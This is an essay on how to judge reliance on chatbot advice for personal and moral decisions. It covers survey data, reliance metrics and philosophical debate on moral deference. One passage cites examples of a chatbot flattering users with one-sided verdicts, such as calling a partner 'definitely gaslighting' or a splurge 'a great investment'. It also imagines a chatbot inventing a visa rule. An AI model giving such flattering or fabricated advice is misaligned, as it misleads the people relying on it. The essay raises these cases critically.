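# Appropriate reliance on AI advice for moral and personal decisions

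## Asking a chatbot what to do when no answer can be checked

Researchers who study appropriate reliance on AI advice ask when a person should act on an AI system's recommendation and when they should not. Most of their experiments use questions with known answers, so that the experimenter can see whether a participant followed good or bad advice. But people also ask chatbots whether to leave a partner, change career, forgive a friend or break a promise. The answers to these value-laden questions depend partly on what matters, morally or to the person asking, and not only on facts. Experimenters have no answer key for such questions, so it is much less clear what relying on advice well would mean.

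Suppose a hospital abroad offers Mara, a nurse, a post with better pay and more responsibility. Her father is ill, and she provides most of his care. She leans towards staying, but she describes her situation to a chatbot and asks what she should do. The chatbot recommends going, on the grounds that the higher pay would cover a professional carer and that such an offer may not come again. Mara takes the post. Nobody can check whether she was right to take it. Still, it seems possible to rely on a chatbot badly in a situation like hers, and so presumably also to rely on one well.

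### How many people ask

About one in ten American adults who use the internet have recently asked a chatbot for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. The estimate comes from Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, who screened some 4,000 people in May 2026. They found that 27% had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months, a category that includes entertainment. Within that group, 38% had asked for such advice, and those under 45 were more likely to have done so (43%) than the rest (30%).

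Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) also gives a figure of 10%, from a February 2026 survey, but this is the share of American adults who ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Twice as many use them for medical advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites consumer surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. This estimate is higher at least partly because it covers only people who already use chatbots.

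Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 639,000 conversations from distinct users of its chatbot Claude, taken from a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of the 639,000, people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives, rather than for objective information or general opinions. This figure is rough because an automatic classifier sorted the conversations and Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public. Even a small percentage of chatbot users could be a very large number of people. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and practical guidance, a much wider category than personal advice, is among its leading uses.

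Health is the most common subject in both the survey and the Claude records, but the two sets of percentages measure different things. Rainie and Husser asked people who use AI for social or personal purposes whether they had ever used it to explore each subject, and people could pick several. Anthropic assigned each conversation only to its most prominent topic.

| Subject | Had ever explored it with AI (Rainie and Husser) | Share of guidance conversations (Anthropic) |
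|---|---|---|
| Health | 67% | 27% |
| Career (with education in the survey) | 39% | 26% |
| Money | 41% | 11% |
| Family matters | 31% | – |
| Relationships | – | 12% |

Anthropic's method also classifies some moral questions under other topics. Ethics is one of its nine topics and falls outside the top four, but it would probably classify Mara's conversation as career advice, even though much of her question is about what she owes her father.

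Few figures exist on how often people ask chatbots for moral advice specifically. In two studies in 2025, reported in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 Americans how often they did so, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. A general habit of consulting others on moral matters accounted for most of the link, so some people who already sought moral advice from others seem to be consulting chatbots as well.

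People may increasingly be asking chatbots to settle personal questions for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their own chat histories. They define oracle use as asking a chatbot to supply the interpretation, verdict, decision or wording on a subjective personal question, rather than options or considerations. Among a given person's subjective personal questions, the odds that a question took this form rose by about 40% a year, but such requests did not grow as a share of all the donors' messages. The researchers also found no significant overall change in an older public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The evidence for a rise is therefore suggestive, and it comes only from people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters, which was a condition of taking part.

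### Advice, trust and reliance

All of these figures measure how often people ask for advice, and people can ignore the advice they get. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Describing what Mara did after she asked requires defining a few terms.

Advice is a recommendation about what to believe or do, or a set of considerations bearing on that question, which the recipient is free to reject. Reliance means letting advice change what one believes, decides or does. Mara had been leaning towards staying but went after the chatbot recommended going, so she relied on it. If she had already decided to go, going after the recommendation would be weak evidence of reliance, since she might have gone anyway. Reliance comes in degrees, and Mara would have relied on the chatbot less if she had let it persuade her only to ask the hospital for a later starting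 date.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on decisions made with AI, describes trust as the attitude that a system will help its users in a situation of uncertainty, and contrasts it with reliance, which an observer can see in behaviour. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. Mara might think highly of the chatbot and stay at home regardless. Or she might think little of it but follow its recommendation because the hospital wants an answer by morning and nobody else is awake. In both cases, predictions of her behaviour based on a questionnaire about her trust would be wrong.

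To rely on advice appropriately is to rely on it when, and as much as, one should. In the research that Raees and Papangelis review, this means that people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Both definitions assume that somebody knows which advice was correct.

### The parts of Mara's question that can be checked

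Mara can check the answers to some of her questions. The hospital's contract states her pay, and the immigration authority publishes the visa rules, including whether she could bring her father with her. If the chatbot gets one of these wrong and Mara believes it, she has over-relied on it in the ordinary sense, which raises no philosophical difficulty.

Her father's prognosis is harder to check, though it is still a matter of fact. A doctor might give him a 70% chance of living another two years. His death within a year would not show that the estimate was wrong, because it left a 30% chance that he would die within the two years. But Mara or anyone else can check the forecaster's record over many patients to see whether about seven in ten of those given a 70% chance survived. They could check a chatbot's forecasts the same way.

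Suppose Mara knows the pay, the rules and the likely course of the illness. She still has to decide how to weigh her father's wish to have her near against her own working life, and whether paying for good care is enough to meet her obligations to him. Her question is value-laden because two sensible people could agree on every fact in the case and still disagree about these things.

The evaluative part of advice can depend on the factual part. If the recommendation that Mara move was based on the belief that her father could join her, and the visa rules forbid it, the recommendation has lost its support, whatever anyone thinks daughters owe their fathers. Checking facts can therefore catch a good deal of bad reliance on value-laden advice. Other facts are hard to check because the choice itself affects them. If Mara stays, she will never find out how she would have felt about the move after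 five years, and if she goes, the move will have changed her by the time she finds out.

### Three meanings of "no correct answer"

Researchers who study personal advice usually say that the remaining, evaluative part has no correct answer, or something more cautious. Cheng and colleagues write of questions with no universally agreed ground truth, and Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, say that there may be no single objectively correct answer. Such phrases can cover three different situations. We cannot tell from disagreement alone which of them we are in, since people also disagree about matters that have a true answer.

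*There is no fact of the matter.* Perhaps nothing about Mara, her father or morality settles whether going is better than staying. A philosopher could hold this about all moral questions, or only about hard cases in which the goods at stake can't be measured on one scale. Either way, no adviser can be better than Mara at finding the answer, because there isn't one, and she can't get it wrong by following the chatbot or by ignoring it. If some ways of relying on the chatbot are still better than others, the difference must lie in how she reaches the decision, such as whether she grasped what she was giving up, or in how she relates to the decision afterwards, such as whether she can take responsibility for it when her father asks. If none of this matters, she could have decided just as well by tossing a coin.

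*There is a fact, but nobody can verify it.* Perhaps Mara really does have a duty to stay, but no later event will establish this. If she leaves and thrives, her success does not show that she was free to leave, and she never sees the life in which she stayed. On this reading, one adviser can be more accurate than another, and accuracy remains the aim, but nobody can measure it directly. Mara has to judge the chatbot by indirect signs: whether its reasons hold up when she examines them, whether it recommends the same thing when she tells the story from her father's side, and how well it answers related questions that can be checked. Appropriate reliance would mean relying on it as far as these signs warrant, which might be a great deal or hardly at all. The signs are weak, since an adviser that is excellent on visa rules may be poor on what children owe their parents.

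*The answer is correct only relative to the person.* Going could be right for Mara and wrong for a colleague with the same offer and an equally sick father, because the two care about different things. There is still a right answer for Mara, and she holds much of the evidence for it, while the chatbot has only what she typed. Reliance is appropriate so far as the recommendation suits her. She can still misread what she wants or overlook the option that would serve it. Advice may also help her by provoking a reaction. Cheng and colleagues mention studies of coin flips in which people's feelings about the result reflected the preference they already had, so disappointment on reading "go" might have been a sign that Mara wanted to stay.

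Knowing what a person values does not always settle what they should do, though. Park and colleagues describe someone who puts family first and must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. An adviser could use that value to argue for keeping the time, because being present is a way of caring, or for taking the promotion, because the extra money would support the family. Mara's chatbot made the second kind of argument when it used her concern for her father as a reason to leave him with a carer.

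A single decision can involve more than one of these situations. Suppose Mara once promised her father that she would never leave him to strangers. Whether the promise still binds her may have an answer that nobody can verify, while whether she would enjoy running a ward in another country is relative to her. An idea of appropriate reliance that suits one question may be useless for the other.

People do not seem to decide whether a moral question has a right answer before they ask a chatbot about it. Zheng and colleagues also measured how strongly their participants believed that moral questions have objectively right answers. After controlling for religious practice, they found that participants who believed this more strongly sought moral advice from chatbots no more often than those who believed it less.

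### Advice that is bad whichever meaning applies

Some advice is still better than other advice, even when no answer can be checked. Anthropic gives three examples of verdicts that its chatbot should avoid: agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them based on a one-sided account, telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", and calling an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself". The first is a mistake whether or not the person should leave the partner, because the chatbot has only one side's account and answers as if it had both.

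Mara's chatbot could have failed in similar ways. It could have invented a visa rule, assured her that her father would not mind when it knew nothing about him beyond her message, or told her to leave without speaking to him first. Relying on such advice would be a mistake under all three meanings. Avoiding these failures is a useful minimum standard for anyone evaluating a chatbot, but it does not help in judging the advice Mara actually received, which was sensible enough, though the chatbot might equally well have advised the opposite. Anthropic lists what good guidance from AI looks like as an open question.

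Three standards could apply when no answer can be checked. Under *reflective endorsement*, Mara's reliance was appropriate if she would approve of it after informed reflection. Under *value consistency*, it was appropriate if going abroad fits the values she already held. Under *preserved deliberation*, it was appropriate if she still weighed and judged the options herself, whatever she then decided.

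## How reliance is scored when the right answer is known

Early research on appropriate reliance dealt with machines whose performance engineers could measure. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call inappropriate reliance on automation "misuse" and rejection of its capabilities "disuse".

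Both failures depend partly on how well people's trust matches what the machine can do, which Lee and See call calibration. If an autopilot can safely handle 95% of the situations it encounters, a pilot who expects it to handle all of them overtrusts it, and one who expects it to handle half distrusts it. Trust should also vary with capability, so a pilot who trusts two autopilots almost equally when one fails far more often has what Lee and See call poor resolution. Trust should be specific too, since a pilot might reasonably trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land.

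Researchers who study decisions made with AI mostly want to score behaviour rather than trust. The simplest way is to count how often people end up accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis found this approach in 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Its weakness is that it credits people with relying well on the AI even when they would have given the right answer without it.

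### Two ratios for switching and holding firm

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for two answers, one before the advice and one after it. On a yes-or-no question, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The researchers drop the four in which the advice matches the first answer, because nobody can tell whether a person who keeps an answer that the AI shares is relying on the AI or on themselves. They use the remaining four to calculate two ratios:

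Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose a participant's initial answer differs from the AI's in 50 cases. In 30 of them, the participant is wrong and the AI is right. The participant switches to the AI's answer in 21 of these, so relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70. In the other 20, the participant is right and the AI is wrong. The participant keeps their answer in 12 of these, so relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 0.60. The nine failures to switch in the first group are under-reliance, and the eight switches in the second group are over-reliance.

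This participant answers 33 of 50 cases correctly. They would have got 20 right by ignoring the AI and 30 by always following it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. By that definition, the participant relied on the AI appropriately across these 50 cases, despite making 17 mistakes.

Neither ratio means much without the other. A person who always switches scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who switches at random 70% of the time scores about 0.70 and 0.30. The participant in the example can evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, because they switched to correct advice 70% of the time and to incorrect advice only 40% of the time.

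The same comparison casts doubt on part of what Schemmer and colleagues concluded from their experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice in 29.59% of the relevant cases and kept their correct answers despite wrong advice in 71.87%. They therefore switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. The researchers took the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants may just have been reluctant to change their minds. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so the highlighting may have helped them a little. Accuracy with the AI's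 help was not significantly better than without it, and by the researchers' definition neither group relied on the AI appropriately.

Experimenters score reliance against an answer key. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers warn that the overall gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

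### Judging reliance by what one could expect

Scoring each case by its outcome can give odd results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications. The AI makes the same prediction about both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Scored by outcome, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, though nobody could have told the two cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was *expected* to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure should follow the AI, and was right to do so even when it errs.

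*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea. In its model, a person chooses between their own first answer and the AI's recommendation. The *reliance level* is the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two differ. The appropriate level is that of an ideally rational decision-maker, who knows how reliable each recommendation is given the available clues and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A person who follows the AI more often than that over-relies on it, and one who follows it less often under-relies. A scoring rule sets the payoff for each answer, depending on the truth.

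Guo and colleagues then separate the points lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from those lost by following it in the wrong cases. In the same 50 disagreements, suppose each correct final answer earns one point. Always following the AI earns 30 points, more than always ignoring it, so 30 is the baseline. If we assume for simplicity that the clues would always let an ideal reasoner tell who was right, that reasoner would score 50, so using the two recommendations well could add 20 points.

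The participant followed the AI in 29 cases (21 good switches and 8 bad ones), one fewer than the ideal 30. An ideal reasoner who could follow it only 29 times would score 49, so the participant's slightly low reliance lost one of the 20 available points, a *reliance loss* of 0.05. The participant scored only 33, having lost another 16 points by switching in the wrong cases, a *discrimination loss* of 0.80. Because most of the loss came from choosing the wrong cases, telling this participant to trust the AI more or less would help very little.

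Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. To reduce that loss, explanations would have to help people tell when to follow the AI, which lowering their trust in it would not do by itself.

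### Weight of advice

Many answers are a matter of degree, and people can move part of the way towards advice. Psychologists measure this with the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance between a person's first answer and the advice that the person then moves:

Weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone guesses that 40% of a town's households own a car. An adviser says 80%, and the person settles on 70%. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75. A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

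People give more weight to advisers who seem better, though not by a large margin. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled data from 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice of advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for descriptions that suggested high quality.

The formula does not include the correct answer. If 75% of the households own a car, the advice cut the person's error from 35 points to 5. If only 30% do, it raised the error from 10 points to 40. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. It measures how much the advice influenced the person, so a researcher needs other information to judge whether that influence was good.

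Weight of advice, the fraction of the distance a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, is easy to apply to moral questions. An experimenter can ask people to rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to break a certain promise, show them a chatbot's rating, and ask again. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that this is the only one of the usual measures of reliance that extends to answers on a continuous scale. But a weight of 0.75 on the promise question doesn't show whether the person was gullible or had noticed a consideration they missed at first.

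The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases from their ratios too. This is a serious gap for personal advice, because agreement can have its own effects. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. If Mara had already been leaning towards the post abroad and the chatbot had told her to take it, she might have stopped thinking about alternatives, and neither measure would have counted this as reliance.

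### What fails when nobody knows what is correct

Most of these measures lose an essential part when the answer key goes.

| Measure | What a researcher must know | What remains without an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of trust | How much the person trusts the adviser, and how capable it is | The amount of trust |
| Relative AI reliance | Who was right before the person switched | The number of switches |
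| Relative self-reliance | Who was right before the person held firm | The number of answers kept |
| Doing better than person or AI alone | The accuracy of all three | Nothing |
| Appropriate reliance level | The payoff of each answer, given the truth | The actual reliance level |
| Weight of advice | First answer, advice and final answer | The whole measure |

A researcher can't calculate the two ratios here, because they can't tell which cases belong in which denominator. For example, if staying was wrong, Mara's change from staying to going was a correct switch and raises relative AI reliance. If staying was right, the same change was over-reliance and lowers relative self-reliance.

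How serious this problem is depends on why there is no answer key. If a moral truth exists but nobody can verify it, Mara's ratios have values that nobody can calculate. If there is no moral truth, the ratios are undefined. If the right answer depends on the person, each participant needs a separate key, and two nurses who took the same advice in the same circumstances could deserve opposite scores.

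Using expectations instead of outcomes doesn't remove the problem, because expecting the chatbot to outperform Mara requires some idea of what performing well would be. The account by Guo and colleagues is more adaptable, since their scoring rule could in principle use Mara's own priorities as the payoffs. A researcher would then have to find out what those priorities are and how strongly she holds them. If the chatbot's advice had made her care more about her career, the researcher would also have to choose between her payoffs from before the conversation and those from after it.

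Reliance is also harder to measure in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation has relied on the chatbot. They also note that a chatbot may influence how a person frames a question over many turns, so there may be no independent first answer to compare with the last. They suggest tracking influence turn by turn or measuring how closely a person's final text resembles the chatbot's. These methods detect reliance better, but like the weight of advice, they do not show whether it was appropriate.

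Raees and Papangelis similarly find that researchers across the field have tested measures of reliance mostly on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, where people accept or reject a single recommendation. Text from generative AI often has no fixed correct answer to compare it with, and they say it may need different measures, which few researchers have explored. They also recommend measuring whether users engage critically with advice, take ownership of their decisions and keep their agency. Researchers could measure all of these without knowing the correct answer, but would still need a reason to think that these behaviors make reliance appropriate.

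### Using other people's answers as the key

One way to keep using the ratios is to have experts decide which answer is correct. A researcher could describe Mara's situation to ten family counsellors and, if seven of them say she should stay, mark "stay" as correct. Her decision to go would then count as over-reliance.

There is some precedent for treating agreement as success, though the agreement is among the people making the decision. Fok and Weld draw on Laughlin and Adamopoulos's research on group problem-solving, which distinguishes tasks with a demonstrably correct answer from judgemental tasks, which have none. A group succeeds at a judgemental task if its members reach a consensus on what to do. If Mara and her father agreed that she should go, they would have succeeded in this sense, whatever the counsellors thought.

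The choice of panel could also determine the score. Ten career advisers might well say "go", and Mara's reliance would then be scored as appropriate even though she had done nothing differently. A researcher could not choose between the panels by their track records, as one can with medical forecasts. Experts are more useful on narrower factual questions. Counsellors who have seen many families separate may know which arrangements tend to break down, and Mara could use that knowledge whichever way she decides.

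Majority public opinion is an easier answer key to obtain, and there is a case for using it if the question has a true answer. When many people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is very likely to be right. But people who share a culture don't judge independently, and on a moral question nobody can check that they are right more often than not. If the right answer depends on the person, the majority view is mostly irrelevant because it reflects what would suit other people, and a nurse with unusual priorities would score badly for acting on them.

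Chatbots could also change the answer key. Ibrahim and colleagues list the risk that whole communities will adopt similar advice from AI and make similar decisions. Suppose most people now think that someone in Mara's position should stay, and chatbots persuade enough of them that she should go. Following the recommendation to go would count as over-reliance this year, but a few years later it would count as appropriate reliance just because so many people had followed it.

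### Using later satisfaction as the key

Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance on a chatbot for subjective questions by its results for the user. Reliance is appropriate if the user achieves the outcome they wanted, and it is over-reliance if they do not. Under-reliance is when a user does not rely on the chatbot and misses an outcome they could have achieved only by relying on it. For advice, the researchers suggest measuring outcomes such as goal completion, well-being and satisfaction with the decision, possibly days or weeks later.

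This has a clear advantage over a panel or a poll, because the person who has to live with the decision judges it. It also lets researchers look for harm that they would miss by reading the advice. But it brings back the problem that Fok and Weld found with loans. Mara may bitterly regret leaving if her father dies suddenly a month later, or be delighted she went if he lives for years and enjoys visiting her. The advice and her reasons for taking it are the same in both cases, and neither she nor the chatbot could have predicted which would happen.

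The definitions also require comparing how a person's life went with how it would have gone had they chosen differently, which nobody can observe. Mara might be happy abroad but have been just as happy at home, and the chatbot would then get credit for happiness she would have had without it. Researchers can partly solve this by giving a random set of people access to a chatbot and comparing their average satisfaction with that of people without access. This would show whether access helped on average, but not which people were right to follow the advice they got.

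A more basic difficulty is that the advice may affect a person's satisfaction with the decision as well as the decision itself. A chatbot that keeps assuring Mara that she chose bravely could make her more content with either choice. Her contentment also wouldn't answer the moral part of her question.

### Scoring only the facts

The remaining option is to score reliance only on the parts of the advice that have known right answers. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that chatbots mix factual information with suggestions about what to do, and propose measuring which components of a response people accept. They also suggest controlled studies with planted errors. An experimenter could put one false visa rule among four true statements about pay and care costs, then record which statements participants believed and whether they checked any. Both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would work again,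 provided participants first gave their own answer on each point.

This is the soundest of the four substitutes because it measures something clearly worth measuring. But the score covers only Mara's beliefs about the facts and leaves out how she used them to decide. She could accept the four true statements, reject the false one, and then take the post only because the chatbot told her to. Another nurse could believe the false rule and still weigh everything else carefully.

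A researcher also cannot always separate the facts from the evaluation. "Good care is available near your father's home" is partly a claim about local services and partly a judgement about what care would be good for him. Choosing which facts to mention also involves evaluation. A chatbot could steer Mara towards going by telling her about the salary, the training and the excellent local carers, or towards staying by telling her how often older people become lonely when a child moves away. Every statement in both answers could be true, so she could score perfectly on either.

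## Philosophical arguments about deferring on moral questions

Suppose there were a way to check answers to moral questions, and Mara knew that her chatbot answered them reliably. Philosophers disagree about whether she should then believe what it told her. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as readily as a map app gives directions. He is happy to depend on the map app but thinks something is wrong with depending on the moral one, even if moral truths are objective and the app gets them right.

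Moral deference means adopting a moral judgement because an adviser holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. Suppose Mara asks the app whether she may break her promise never to leave her father to strangers. If the answer helps her understand why she may, she has taken advice but hasn't deferred, because her belief no longer depends on trusting the app.

Howell sees little wrong with accepting an adviser's moral conclusion because the adviser knows more about the facts, such as how patients fare with paid carers. He is more uneasy about *derivative* deference, in which a believer, for example, relies on a priest to weigh values the believer already holds. He is most troubled by *foundational* deference, in which the believer adopts a new value because the priest holds it.

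### Why deferring seems odd

The philosopher Sarah McGrath presents this unease as a puzzle. People readily defer to experts about obscure facts of science or geography. If there are obscure moral facts too, some people are presumably better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) quotes one of McGrath's explanations, that we have no independent access to the moral facts. Mara therefore can't check a moral adviser's record as she could a medical forecaster's. She can only compare the adviser's verdicts with her own moral reasoning.

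This is a good reason to be cautious about any actual chatbot. But as Sliwa points out, it doesn't explain why Mara would do better to decide alone, since she can't check her own record independently either. We also accept other people's mathematics, though we can check it only by doing more mathematics. Howell thinks deferring to the app would still seem wrong even if we knew it was reliable, so doubts about reliability can't be the whole explanation.

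Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, suggest that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If that were the only reason, the suspicion should fade when the adviser is clearly better at moral questions than the person deferring.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from a reliable adviser but argues that they may still lack moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Mara understands why she may break the promise if she can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, work from the reasons to the conclusion and back, and do the same in a similar case.

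Suppose an app tells Mara that she may break a promise to her father, and this is right because he feared being left with people he didn't know and has since chosen a carer he likes. If Mara understands this reason, she can see that it wouldn't apply to a nursing home where the staff change every week, which she couldn't tell just from knowing that the app said yes.

Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly. It also affects the moral worth of what they do, which depends on doing the right thing for the right reasons. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives correct change out of self-interest and so deserves no moral credit. Hills adds a well-meaning shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper has better motives but is still not responding to what makes the action right.

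Howell doubts that the fault in deferring is quite a lack of understanding. He imagines Alastair, a skilled ethicist who has reasoned his way to a false conclusion through a subtle error. Alastair doesn't understand why his conclusion is true, because it is false, but he doesn't have the deferrer's fault. Howell also imagines Ursula, who reliably does and feels the right thing but can't explain it well. She lacks much of what Hills requires for understanding and still seems admirable. Howell concludes that the trouble with a deferred belief is that it is isolated from the person's character. For example, Mara might accept the app's verdict that she may go and still feel like a traitor every time she phones home.

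Hills replies that a belief taken on trust can fit well with a person's other beliefs and motives, and that a judgement reached by intuition can be just as isolated. This seems right, so isolation is a risk of deferring rather than a necessary result.

Neither account shows that Mara should ignore a reliable adviser. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that this makes it bad or that people would understand more by disregarding it. Hills herself concludes that a virtuous person would rarely defer, but that deferring is sometimes acceptable. She compares deferring with drinking. A temperate person would stop at one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to do the same. Likewise, some people should practise judging for themselves, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them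 what to do.

### Bias, skill and the risk of doing wrong

Sliwa goes further and denies that moral deference is a special problem. She describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust and do what the friend says. Their deference doesn't seem disturbing. They have reason to distrust their own judgement, because they would benefit if the request were fair. In other cases, the friend may be better at spotting unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

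Hills distinguishes such advice from pure testimony, because people who take advice examine it critically before accepting it. Sliwa answers that more thinking can make matters worse when a person's thinking is biased. Mara wants the job, so she has a motive to conclude that her promise no longer binds her. If a trusted friend says it still does, more reflection may only help her find reasons to reject the friend's answer.

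Sliwa also explains why deference looks bad in some cases. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child if it would ruin his expensive suit. Sliwa argues that his fault is that he doesn't already know the answer, and that since he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. In another, a woman believes that eating meat is wrong because one friend says so. Thoughtful people disagree on this question, so she has no reason to think that this friend is right, just as the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle its authenticity by picking one expert. In other cases, people ask for advice only so that they can blame the adviser later.

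Her defence covers fewer chatbot conversations than it might seem to. A chatbot has no stake in whether Mara goes, but it has only her account, so any bias in that account may carry over into its answer. Thoughtful people might also disagree about her promise, in which case one confident answer is weak evidence, particularly if different wording would have changed the chatbot's answer.

Enoch (2014) argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* that deferring can be a duty. Other things being equal, we should minimise our risk of doing wrong, so we may be obliged to defer to an expert who is more likely to be right. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen recounts Enoch's own example. When fighting breaks out involving Israel, Enoch is swept up in nationalist feeling and regrets it weeks later. His colleague Alon reaches the sober view much sooner. Enoch concludes that he should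 adopt Alon's opinion of a new conflict, especially if he has to vote on it.

Enoch still thinks deference seems fishy, and he explains this in terms of emotion. Moral feelings usually respond to particular features of a situation. Mara might be moved by the thought of her father eating alone, but someone who knows that leaving is wrong only because a reliable source said so has nothing so specific to respond to.

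Enoch can judge Alon's record once he has calmed down. Mara could test a chatbot similarly by asking it about past quarrels that she now sees clearly. This would give her some evidence of its reliability, though only by the standard of her own calmer judgement.

Knutzen objects that Enoch's principle would require people to defer whenever someone else was even slightly more likely to be right. He compares moral life to raising children, which parents may do themselves even if someone else would do it better. He thinks people must take reasonable care not to wrong others, but needn't live the morally safest life. He agrees that they should defer to a better judge when the stakes are high and the decision is urgent.

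He also distinguishes forming a belief by deference from continuing to hold it on that basis. A student may accept a professor's moral conclusion in class and work out the reasons later. If the student still believes it twenty years later only because the professor said so, something has gone wrong, though this would be fine for a belief about the range of arctic foxes. Knutzen explains this partly by arguing that people owe one another justifications. Mara's father is entitled to ask why she thinks she may leave, and "a reliable source told me" is a poor answer.

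### Advice without a life behind it

These arguments apply to both human and artificial advisers. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) objects to machines in particular. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue it, he will probably live another decade in poorer health. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

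Sparrow thinks Adam's reasoning is a caricature of moral thought. He contrasts Adam with a man who uses an app to work out mortgage payments and another who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. If the advice turns out to be wrong, these two can console themselves that they chose sensibly, but Adam can't, because the decision about his father remains his own. Sparrow holds that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, whereas anyone could in principle do a calculation for someone else.

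He also claims that facts and ethical theory are worth the same whoever supplies them, but that the most valuable moral advice comes from people who have faced something similar. The force of that advice depends partly on the adviser's life experience, which a machine lacks.

Adam's responsibility doesn't show that he was wrong to defer. He would be just as responsible if he had followed a wise friend, and just as complacent if he had slept soundly afterwards. Sparrow's point about advisers is more persuasive. Suppose a nurse who once left her own sick mother tells Mara that the guilt fades but never quite goes. Mara has reason to take this seriously because the nurse has been through it. If a chatbot produced the same sentence as though from experience, the sentence would be false. But the argument that a carer her father chose is not a stranger is equally good from a nurse or a chatbot.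 Sparrow therefore gives Mara a reason not to treat the chatbot as a moral authority, but no reason to ignore its arguments.

### Delphi and the artificial moral adviser

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues built Delphi, a system somewhat like Howell's imaginary app. A user typed a short description of an action and received a brief verdict. Delphi judged that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save your child is okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong. Its training data paired short descriptions, many of them from Reddit, with judgements by crowdworkers.

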